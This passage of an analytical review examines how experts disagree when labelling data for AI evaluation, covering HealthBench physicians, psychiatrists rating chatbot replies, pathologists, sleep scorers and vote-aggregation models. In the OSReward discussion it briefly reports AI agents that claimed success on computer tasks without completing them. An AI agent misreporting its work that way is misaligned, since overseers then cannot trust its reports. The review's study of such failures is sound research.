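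For significance, by contrast, even the raw agreement is low. Two scientists who both thought a criticism was correct rated its significance differently four times in ten. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call significance the most subjective of the three judgements. More information about the paper might settle some of these disputes, but scientists can also understand a criticism equally well and disagree about how much it matters.

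### Reasoning steps

Agreement on reasoning steps is harder to assess because some projects remove part of the disagreement while collecting labels. For PRM800K, for example, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels for steps in mathematical solutions. People could join the main phase of labelling only if they matched the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers had already marked which steps in those questions could reasonably count as incorrect.

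The checks continued in the main phase, with the researchers randomly mixing 10 to 20 further test problems into the work in each of its ten rounds. They removed labellers whose work quality had dropped too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. They showed labellers the correct final answer, which could help them notice their misunderstandings, but not a model solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

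These precautions suit calculations, but the test measures only how closely a labeller's judgements match the researchers'. It excludes both careless labellers and careful ones who disagree with the researchers about what counts as a reasonable step, and it cannot distinguish between them.

The "neutral" label allowed for some differences in interpretation, but its definition varied. The project's main description counts subtly misleading steps as neutral. The summary of the labelling instructions defines a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress towards the solution. Under that definition, a subtly misleading step could be negative instead.

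In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well physicians agreed on which steps in medical reasoning were wrong. They had language models insert errors into sound chains of reasoning, and two physicians separately checked 1,000 of the altered chains. The physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.50, so the labels were fairly evenly balanced and their distribution did little to lower kappa.

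The figure probably overstates how well the physicians would have agreed if they had labeled the errors without suggestions. The system proposed the same error labels to both, and a label stood unless the physician changed it, so two physicians who accepted every label without reading the chain would have agreed perfectly.

The single kappa also covers 14 very different types of error. One type includes confusing milligrams with micrograms, which is wrong by any standard. Another is an unnecessary step, such as ordering an MRI for a patient who clearly has appendicitis. Doctors can reasonably disagree about when a diagnosis is clear enough to skip the scan.

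The team then removed some of the remaining disagreement before releasing the data. A second physician checked almost every record, but the team adopted physicians' corrections only if at least two of three language models supported them. It excluded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate cases because their corrections failed this vote. The rejected corrections may have included both mistakes and sound clinical objections.

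*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports a much larger gap between kinds of step, but the raters in that comparison were AI models. The study concerns a system that answers questions by searching documents. One language model, QwQ-32B, labelled the system's steps as good or bad, and another, Claude Opus 4.7, relabelled 500 of them under the same rules.

| Kind of step | Steps | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
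|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Searching for documents | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The only human check compared the research team with QwQ-32B on 50 complete solutions, and the two agreed on 84% of steps. That figure doesn't measure how well people agree with each other either.

The kappa of 0.12 is imprecise because it is based on only 50 reasoning steps. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.40, which is still well below the value for answer steps. Agreement may be higher on answer steps partly because the labelling prompt includes the correct answer, which makes a final answer easier to judge. A reasoning step counts as good only if it extracts useful information from the documents or identifies specific missing information. *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement to the subjectivity of deciding what is new and useful.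 People may well have the same difficulty, but comparing two models cannot establish that.

### Parts and wholes

Evidence is mixed on whether experts agree more on small questions than on one large one. Small questions might produce more agreement because experts giving a broad verdict must each decide what to look at and how much weight to give it.

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees separately review about a tenth of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite these experiments as a reason to examine individual criticisms instead of overall verdicts. But the scientists in their own study did no better by a similar measure. When one scientist rejected an item, the other accepted it about two-thirds of the time. The comparison is rough because the papers, fields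 and raters were different, and because two raters are less likely to agree by chance on a rare verdict than on a common one.

The Spanish dermatology study allows a fairer comparison because the same five people judged the same lesions. They agreed better on whether a lesion was asymmetrical overall than on most of its individual structures. Kappa was 0.46 for asymmetry of colour and 0.49 for asymmetry of structure. When the observers had to say whether a lesion was asymmetrical along zero, one or two axes, the values fell to 0.35 and 0.36. Part of this drop occurs because Fleiss' kappa treats one axis against two as a complete mismatch.

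However, observers didn't always agree less on narrow questions. They agreed most on shiny white streaks, which are a single, specific structure. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues favour features that most dermatologists can identify easily, and ease of identification fits their results better than feature size does. Breaking "is this lesion suspicious?" into smaller questions will help only if experts can answer the smaller questions more consistently.

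Agreement is lowest when experts choose the parts for themselves. In the melanoma study, the features that clinicians picked overlapped by only 0.28. In the study of peer reviews, a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the criticisms that the first had made of the same paper, an estimate based on a language model's comparisons. A fixed checklist removes this kind of disagreement because everyone answers the same questions. But whoever writes the list decides what matters, and the physicians whose own answers met only a third of the criteria might have written a different one.

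A fixed list of criteria can make total scores more consistent than the individual labels. The two groups of physicians in *ClinConsensus* disagreed on about 7 of the 30 criteria for a typical answer. On average, though, one group marked only about one more criterion per answer as met than the other, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. This helps a developer who compares models by their average scores, but not a doctor who corrects a single concept.

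## Why experts disagree

Two experts may disagree about a label because of a slip, missing information, a borderline case, a vague criterion or different professional standards. A table of labels doesn't show which of these is the cause, because it records only a yes from one expert and a no from the other.

Slips, such as clicking the wrong box, are errors. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) calls legitimate differences "variation" rather than "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

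Experts can disagree when they have to guess at missing facts that would change the label. A psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's reply to a single message has to imagine who sent it, and a colleague may imagine someone else. Experts can also disagree when they have all the facts, if a case is so close to the line between two categories that a slight difference in how they weigh the evidence changes the label.

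Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give an example of vague criteria. Annotators read a sentence saying that patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a fibrosis, and had to name the relation between the drug and the disease. Some chose "cause" and others "side effect". By definition, a cause is sufficient to produce the disease, while a side effect is only a possible result of the drug, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed.

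Experts who understand the case and the criterion in the same way may still have different standards for a good answer. Expertise can even add disagreement. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences mentioned a physician who first identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked a causal relation between the two, because they knew that one causes the other. Lay annotators read the sentence more literally and marked no relation.

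### Noise or information

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want organisations to reduce most of these kinds of disagreement. At one insurance company, they found that underwriters' premiums for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as the staff had expected. A customer should not pay more because of which underwriter handles the file. But Kahneman and his colleagues don't object to every difference of opinion. An article on their book in The Conversation notes that diversity of opinion is highly desirable in many situations.

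Aroyo and Welty regard disagreement as information about the case. In their experiments, every annotator agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". They disagreed about a sentence saying that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. This disagreement shows that the second sentence is a poor example for teaching a model what "treats" means, which a single label would hide.

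They also argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to choose answers they don't believe. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about a woman who had come "here" to escape the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to medicine. It cites kappas of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting poor blood supply from recordings of brain activity. These figures show that doctors often disagree on tasks that sound objective, but not that the disagreement is informative, since tired or careless doctors would also produce low kappas.

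Aroyo and Welty go too far when they write that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their own method assumes otherwise, because it labels annotators as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally don't agree with any other annotator. This is a sensible way to find people who click at random, but it could also exclude a lone specialist who is right. Basile and colleagues warn that on complex cases most annotators can be wrong and the real experts can be in the minority.

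The two camps disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Plank accepts that some differences are errors and describes telling them apart from legitimate variation as an open problem. Both camps would correct a careless mistake. They disagree about what to do when criteria are vague or annotators apply different standards, and in those cases the right response depends on what the label is for. A patient with a suspicious mole needs one decision, which should not depend on who is on duty. A developer who trains a model on that case also needs to know that dermatologists disagreed. The clinic can make one decision and still record the disagreement.

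### HealthBench: 186 physicians

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of medical conversations for testing language models. Physicians decided whether the models' answers met written criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, by 186 physicians. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each made up of one prompt, one answer and one criterion.

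| Source of variance in the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The criterion's share mainly reflects differences in how hard the criteria are to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed.

The remainder also includes real differences between answers, and the rate of dispute gives a rough estimate of their size. Half the average squared difference between two labels for the same case estimates the variance within a case. About 22% of pairs differed, so this variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. The other 39% comes from differences between cases, and the criteria account for at most 16 points of it. At least 23 points of the 81.8% therefore come from differences between cases rather than from disagreement.

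Much disagreement remains, and missing information explains part of it. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified the uncertainty in 711 of the prompts.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a prompt multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55. Borgohain and Mariathas call this uncertainty reducible, since a better prompt would remove it. But their categories explain only 3.4% of the variance in disputes, so they conclude that most disagreement would remain even with better prompts.

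The conclusion is probably right, but the 3.4% figure understates the effect. When only two physicians judge a case, whether they disagree depends heavily on chance, so even a factor that doubles the risk of disagreement explains little of the variance. If physicians had disagreed about the incomplete prompts as rarely as the complete ones, this set would have contained about 31% fewer disagreements. This estimate assumes that the gaps in the prompts caused the extra disagreements, but the criteria may also have contributed. Physicians disagreed most about the group of criteria on seeking context, where they differed in 30% of cases.

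Medical ambiguity that comes from unsettled science made no detectable difference to whether the HealthBench physicians disagreed (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.82 to 1.25). *Inter-doctor variations in the assessment of functional incapacities by insurance physicians* cites older research by Eisenberg as suggesting that variation between doctors grows with uncertainty. The two findings may be compatible, because Eisenberg's research concerned how doctors practise, whereas the HealthBench physicians judged written answers. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer describes the evidence as unclear.

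The evidence on borderline answers is weaker. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between. But they measured an answer's quality by its share of favourable verdicts, and those verdicts also determine whether a case counts as disputed. When they left out the verdict in question to reduce this circularity, the share of variance explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Their lowest quality group, with a dispute rate of 38.5%, also combines clearly bad answers with middling ones.

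To test the effect of wording, three language models sorted the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones (those calling for a value judgement). Normative criteria had slightly more disputes, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variance. This is a poor test of vagueness, because a normative criterion can be precise and a factual one vague. The models also agreed only moderately about which criteria were normative (kappa = 0.43).

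HealthBench cannot show how many disagreements came from careless mistakes. In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians gave a verdict, so any disagreement was one against one. That split could occur because one physician misread the answer or because physicians as a whole are evenly divided.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues interviewed experts to find out why they disagreed. Three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. They then each rated the same 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Four language models had written the responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD.

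Agreement was poor on every factor. The absolute agreement ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Boundaries refers to how clearly a response states the model's limits and recommends professional help. The table shows five of the factors, with 5 as the best or safest score.

| Factor | ICC | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
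| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. Their ratings of these responses differed from the mean of all three psychiatrists by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 points for responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call this a "high-stakes paradox" because experts agreed least where mistakes are most dangerous. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 points, far less than the gap between Experts A and C on boundaries.

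In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly content if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Expert C stressed that a response suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another.

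The harm ratings don't fit the paper's account of Expert C. The paper's rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, and the psychiatrists saw these definitions beside every response. But Jafari and colleagues interpret high scores as more harm, and conclude that Expert C found the responses both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. Under the rubric, the same scores mean that Expert C found the responses the safest. The rubric's direction is more plausible, because if high scores meant more harm, all three psychiatrists would have placed the average response near the most dangerous end of the scale while giving it good marks for correctness. Expert C may have thought the responses harmless but inadequate.

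The ratings for boundaries are the clearest evidence of a difference in standards. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A had given a 4. Expert C explained that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this an "irreducible normative conflict".

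The wording of the scale probably made the conflict look larger than it was. A score of 2 means the response has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Expert C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Expert A on the referral. If they had labeled the disclaimer and the referral separately, they might well have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but the labels would have shown that this was the dispute.

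Some of the differences in outlook may also come from missing information. Expert B pointed out that raters have to imagine the person who receives the response, and may imagine different people. Expert C worried that nobody knew how isolated a user was or whom they could consult, and Jafari and colleagues trace Expert C's strict demand for disclaimers to this concern. Expert C might have been less strict if the messages had described the users.

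Interviews are an imperfect guide to how experts decide. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to describe their criteria, then modified a language model to imitate each expert. Adding the stated criteria to a description of the expert's background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for one. The experts may have described rules they didn't follow, or the technique may handle longer descriptions badly. Expert C's rule about disclaimers is more credible than most stated criteria because it fits 332 identical scores.

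### How much the individual expert matters

Differences between individual physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians marked a criterion as met. This seems small beside the gaps between the psychiatrists, but a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark a criterion as met in about 69% of cases, and one equally lenient in about 82%. A developer who relied on a single grader could mistake that difference for an improvement in the model.

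The number of experts explains part of the contrast. Among 186 physicians, a few unusual graders hardly affect the total, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists for their different specialties and orientations, and another three might have disagreed much less. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so it is impossible to tell whether a disagreement came from the outlook or the person.

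The scales differed too. Two physicians with different standards give the same yes-or-no verdict whenever an answer satisfies both or neither, but on a five-point scale they might give that answer a 3 and a 5.

HealthBench's physicians also applied criteria that other physicians had already agreed on. The physicians who set the criteria could have settled, before grading began, any dispute over whether a good answer needs a disclaimer. Jafari and colleagues assembled their factors from earlier evaluation schemes, and the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves how much a disclaimer mattered.

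Finally, an analysis like the one of HealthBench can hide differences in outlook, because its term for each physician captures only average strictness. Experts B and C had similar average ratings across all eight factors (3.76 and 3.64), but Expert B's average was 1.41 points higher than Expert C's on boundaries and about 0.8 points lower on each harm factor. These differences largely cancel out in the overall averages, so they would end up in the remainder.

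Borgohain and Mariathas partly checked for this by adding a term for how strictly each physician applied each criterion. Half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion, about 8% of the total, moved to the new term. If differences in general strictness are included, stable differences between physicians would account for about 10% of the total variance, roughly a sixth of the part that reflects disagreement. Physicians may also have settled views about particular kinds of patient, which neither term captures. Physicians in HealthBench clearly apply different standards, but there is no good evidence that this is the main cause of their disagreements.

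### Experts who contradict themselves

Experts sometimes reach different conclusions when they judge the same case twice, so differences between people cannot explain all of the disagreement between experts. In one experiment, 49 pathologists from eight US states examined slides from 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier diagnosis | Agreement between pathologists |
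|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Atypia means that cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, so it lies between the benign and malignant categories. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia in only 53% of cases, and they agreed with themselves only 10 percentage points more often than with colleagues. If they had disagreed with one another only because each applied a different fixed standard, they would have repeated their own diagnoses almost every time. Much of the disagreement about atypia therefore seems to come from slides that the same pathologist could diagnose differently on a second viewing.

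Pathologists also disagree about diagnoses in the lining of the womb. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists* (2024) reviews six studies that reported agreement by diagnosis, and finds the lowest agreement for atypical hyperplasia, an abnormal overgrowth that falls between benign tissue and cancer. But agreement on it ranged from 7.1% to 98.1%, so its borderline status cannot fully explain the disagreement.

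Borgohain and Mariathas estimate from the breast biopsies that physicians' inconsistency with themselves could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder in HealthBench. This is little more than a guess, because it relies on the least repeatable of the four diagnoses and no HealthBench physician judged the same case twice.

Such repeats are rare in medicine generally. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (2025) found 14 relevant studies, eight of which showed level noise and only three occasion noise. These counts may reflect which experiments researchers ran more than which kind of noise is larger.

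Business experts are no more consistent over time. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to rescore some proposals after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and the percentages could come from as few as eight, so they are weak evidence about how often experts change their minds. A new score may also be better than the old one, because the expert may have learned something about the market in those three months.

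### What disagreement does to measured accuracy

When two physicians disagree about a case, a model can match only one of them. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. A model that gave the right verdict on every undisputed case could therefore match at most about 89% of the individual labels, and the missing 11% would not reflect its ability.

Borgohain and Mariathas defend GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that served as HealthBench's judge, by attributing its shortfall mainly to disagreement among the physicians. Its macro-F1 against them was 0.709. The explanation is only partly convincing. Given how often HealthBench's physicians disagreed and how often they gave a "met" verdict, one physician scored against another would get about 0.68, assuming two graders per case. GPT-4.1 was therefore roughly as good as a physician at predicting another physician's verdict. But a model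 that matched every undisputed verdict and sided with the stricter physician on the rest would score about 0.86. Disagreement explains why no judge model could reach 1, but not why GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 instead of 0.86.

Unstable labels can also change how good a model appears. Suppose two panels of experts give the same yes-or-no label to 70% of cases, and a model matches the first panel on 70% of cases. The model could match the second panel on anything from 40% of cases, if the panels differ only where the model matched the first, to 100%, if they differ only where it did not. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (2024) found a milder version of this problem in two real benchmarks, where label noise changed the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

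Borgohain and Mariathas suggest scoring models separately on undisputed and disputed cases. A mismatch with the physicians is probably the model's mistake when the case is undisputed, but in a disputed case the model's answer may match that of the physician whose verdict the benchmark discarded.

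## Turning several judgements into one label

Most training programs need a single label for each concept, step or criterion, so someone has to combine several experts' answers. The simplest rule is majority vote, which works well when the question has a right answer, the experts are about equally good, each is right more often than not, and they make their mistakes independently. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is then right about 90% of the time, because two of them seldom go wrong on the same case. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the concept is easy to misread, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and adding more such experts makes the majority less accurate.

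Majority vote can also be less accurate than the best expert alone. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 79% of the time. The developer would get better labels by ignoring the two weaker experts, but would have to know which ones they are.

### Estimating each expert's reliability

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate experts' reliability when nobody knows the right answers. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, build on this model and give its equations. It has three ingredients:

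- a hidden true label z for each case
- the share μ(c) of all cases whose true label is c
- an error table π for each expert, in which π(c, o) is the probability that the expert gives label o when the true label is c

For a yes-or-no concept, an expert's error table has two free numbers, which are how often she says yes when the feature is present and how often she does when it is absent. Suppose a strict dermatologist says yes for 60% of lesions with an atypical network and 5% of lesions without one. Her yes multiplies the odds of an atypical network by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, while her no divides them by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. The model can therefore correct for differences in strictness, which majority vote cannot do.

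If the tables are known, the probability that a case has true label c is

P(z = c given the labels) = μ(c) × the product of π(c, label given) over all experts / the sum of the same expression over every possible true label

Suppose half of all lesions have the feature. One dermatologist, who is right 90% of the time, says yes, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say no. The expression for yes is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and for no it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of yes is 0.072 / 0.090 = 0.8, although the majority said no. Six dermatologists with 60% accuracy would have to say no to outweigh the one with 90% accuracy. The result also depends on how common the feature is. If only 20% of lesions had it, the same three labels would give a probability of 0.5.

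In practice nobody knows the tables or the true labels, so the method estimates each from the other:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional true label for each case.
2. Estimate the share of each label and every expert's error table from the provisional labels.
3. Use these estimates in the formula above to calculate new probabilities for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the estimates settle.

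For example, suppose the probabilities of "present" for all the lesions one expert has labelled add up to 40, and the lesions she called present contribute 34 of that. The new estimate is that she recognises the feature 34 / 40 = 85% of the time. The method uses no known correct answers, so the only evidence that an expert is reliable is that her labels fit the pattern of everyone else's.

Later models add further ingredients. One called GLAD allows for the difficulty of each case. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, explain that it makes the chance of a correct label depend on the annotator's ability multiplied by the easiness of the case:

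P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when easiness is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. The model therefore gives even a good annotator's label little weight on a very hard case, and a mistake there barely lowers her estimated ability. Another model, MACE, is designed for careless annotators, so it suits an online crowd better than a panel of specialists. It assumes that on each case an annotator either gives the true label or ignores the case and follows a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option.

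STABLEVAL keeps a probability of 0.8 as partial credit instead of turning it into a yes, as a developer who needs one label would. It then averages these credits to score AI systems. Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings that stay the same when some annotators drop out.

The gains are modest. In simulations where 40% of annotators were adversarial, the mean squared error of the systems' scores was 0.0084 with majority vote, 0.0055 with STABLEVAL and 0.0035 with the Dawid and Skene model. With only three labels per case, as is usual with expert panels, STABLEVAL did worse than majority vote (0.0057 against 0.0048), although the paper calls its improvement consistent. On 960 answers from six older language models, judged by 65 people, STABLEVAL's rankings varied least when the set of annotators changed. But with all the annotators included, majority vote, STABLEVAL and the Dawid and Skene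 model ranked the six systems in the same order.

### When agreement misleads the model

The Dawid and Skene model assumes that experts make mistakes independently given the true label, but experts who learned from the same teacher may make the same mistakes. Suppose three dermatologists are each right 80% of the time about a feature that half of all lesions have. Two of them trained together and always give the same label, while the third errs independently and agrees with them on 68% of lesions. The model fits these labels best when it treats the pair as always right and the third dermatologist as right 68% of the time. When she disagrees with the pair, each label is equally likely to be correct, but the model assigns a probability of 100% to the pair's label.

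Taking a majority vote can add little accuracy when judges make the same errors. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 AI models could judge whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. The three best were each right about 90% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. The actual vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. The judges mostly failed on the same runs, typically because the agent had reported success without completing the task.

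The model can also represent a difference in standards only as error. If two dermatologists use the newer definition of an atypical network and the third uses the older one, the model will normally record the difference as errors in the third dermatologist's table, because she is outnumbered. It then gives her judgements less weight on every lesion, including those where the two definitions agree. An expert who gives nearly every response the same score, like the psychiatrist who insisted on disclaimers, ends up with almost no influence. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could "obscure genuine minority perspectives".

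The error table can help distinguish carelessness from a different definition. A careless annotator makes mistakes in both directions and on all sorts of cases, while an expert with a different definition departs from her colleagues mainly in one direction and on similar cases. An overseer who finds the second pattern should look at those cases before giving the expert's judgements less weight.

The model can't work with a single fixed pair of experts unless it has outside information. A yes-or-no concept has five unknowns: the share of cases with the feature and two error rates for each expert. The labels supply only three independent facts, because the shares of the four possible answer combinations add up to 1. For example, if two experts each say yes half the time and agree on 82% of cases, both may be right 90% of the time, or one may always be right and the other right 82% of the time.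 Both explanations predict the same labels, so having the same two experts label more cases won't show which is correct.

One of the datasets in *STABLEVAL* consists of 39 medical summaries graded on three levels by the same two people. That leaves 14 unknowns and only eight independent facts. A program will still print an answer, but the answer depends on the program's starting values and built-in assumptions. The published accuracies of 79% and 65% for the two graders therefore can't come from their labels alone. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that estimates may be unstable when there are very few annotators, but more summaries would not solve the problem here. A third expert on some of the cases would help, as would a set of cases with known answers.

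### Stable labels from experts who disagree

A majority label can look dependable even when the experts behind it agree poorly. *CleanPatrick* examines a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases, some labelled with the wrong diagnosis. Gröger and colleagues asked three practising dermatologists whether the diagnosis was "clearly wrong" for 400 of the photographs. Agreement among the three was low, with an alpha of 0.42, far below Krippendorff's minimum. Yet when the team removed one dermatologist at a time, the remaining pair's labels agreed closely with the original majority, with a kappa between 0.87 and 0.95, and only 3 to 7 of the 400 labels changed.

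The published totals make it possible to work out roughly how the dermatologists voted.

| Votes for "clearly wrong" | Photographs | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | Wrong |
| 2 | 8 | Wrong |
| 1 | about 75 | Not wrong |
| 0 | about 292 | Not wrong |

The majority marked 33 photographs as wrong. Removing each dermatologist in turn changed 3, 7 and 6 labels. A photograph with exactly two votes for "wrong" changes label when either of those voters is removed, so the 16 changes must come from eight such photographs. The figure of 75 is the one that produces an alpha of 0.42, and given the uncertainty in alpha, it could be anywhere from about 60 to 90.

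Most of the disagreement therefore concerned photographs that one dermatologist thought clearly wrong and the other two did not. Removing a dermatologist could never change those labels, because Gröger and colleagues counted a tie as "not wrong". If they had counted ties as "wrong", removing one dermatologist would have changed about 50 labels on average, and kappa would have been about 0.5. The rule suits their purpose of finding only unmistakable errors. But the high kappa results largely from the rule, so it is a poor measure of whether dermatologists agree.

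More annotators and a better formula did not solve the problem either. The main labels in *CleanPatrick* come from 933 online workers with some medical knowledge, whose votes Gröger and colleagues combined using a version of GLAD. These labels matched the dermatologists' majority on 67% of the photographs checked for wrong diagnoses, whereas calling every photograph "not wrong" would have matched it on 92%. The sample covered the model's whole range of certainty, so it may contain a larger share of doubtful photographs than the full collection. The workers may also have had a lower threshold for "clearly" than the dermatologists, and weighting their votes would not correct a threshold that most of them shared.

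### Settling disputes by discussion

Unlike any formula, adjudication lets experts find out why they disagree. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied it using sleep recordings in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*. These recordings include an EEG, a trace of the brain's electrical activity, and sleep technologists assign each 30-second window to one of five sleep stages. The study had 36 technologists work in panels of three, with one night's recording for each panel. They first labelled the windows independently, and panel members disagreed about 4,543 of the 10,349 windows, or 44%.

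The technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed windows online, under pseudonyms. Each saw the others' labels and reasons, chose a label, cited at least one rule from the scoring guidelines, and indicated how far the evidence met it. After each technologist had taken one turn, the panels agreed on 84% of all windows, up from 56%. They still disagreed about 1,667 windows, or 37% of those originally disputed.

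Some disputes seem to have come from how the technologists viewed the data. Panels disagreed more often when some members had rescaled the signals and others had not, but these disputes were no more likely than others to persist. One would expect this if the experts had lacked information that a colleague could supply. In earlier pilot sessions, changing the display sometimes produced agreement without further argument.

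Disputes about features of the signal were much harder to resolve. When only some of a panel cited slow waves, which mark the deepest stage of sleep, the odds of the dispute persisting were nearly 170 times higher. That number is inflated because it relies on the reasons the technologists gave during adjudication. A technologist who insists on deep sleep will cite a rule about slow waves, and a colleague who insists on lighter sleep will cite another rule, so the measure partly just records that they still disagreed.

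The 37% also doesn't measure how many disputes were irresolvable. Each technologist had only one turn, so the first could not answer the other two, and a longer exchange might have settled more disputes. On the other hand, some lone dissenters may have gone along with the majority without changing their minds. Pseudonyms hid everyone's rank, but the screen showed how many votes each stage had.

Adjudication also significantly reduced the share of sleep labelled as REM (rapid eye movement), with changes for individual recordings ranging from −7.5 to +1.4 points. Doctors use this share when they assess sleep disorders. The technologists trusted the new labels more than their first ones, but the study had no independent way to check which were correct.

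In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists discuss 30 disputed windows in person. The technologists had no time limit and could declare a window irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30. These decisions often differed from the majority vote, with a kappa of 0.54. The paper presents this difference as some support for discussion, but the difference shows only that discussion and voting give different labels.

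The results for the individual technologists are more troubling. Kappa between the group's decisions and each technologist's own first labels was 0.63 for one, 0.50 for another and 0.02 for the third. The third was not a poor labeller in general, since their kappa with the majority vote across all 1,920 windows was 0.84, about the same as the others'. The other two may have had better evidence on these 30 windows, or the third may have given way more easily, and the kappas fit both explanations.

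The discussions also showed that disputes can be linked. Three of the 30 were resolved as soon as the technologists had settled an earlier window, because the evidence for a stage sometimes appears only when the stage begins. An adjudicator who receives such cases one at a time and out of order will do unnecessary work and may settle them inconsistently.

### Retinal images, memes and computer tasks

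Discussion has a clearer advantage over voting when one expert notices something small that the others missed. Two people who overlooked a tiny lesion can outvote the one who saw it, but in a discussion she can point it out to them. According to *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Krause and colleagues found that specialists who discussed retinal photographs in person detected substantially more diabetic eye disease than a majority vote did. Detecting more disease doesn't necessarily mean being right more often, but a lesion that everyone can see once someone has pointed it out is good evidence of disease.

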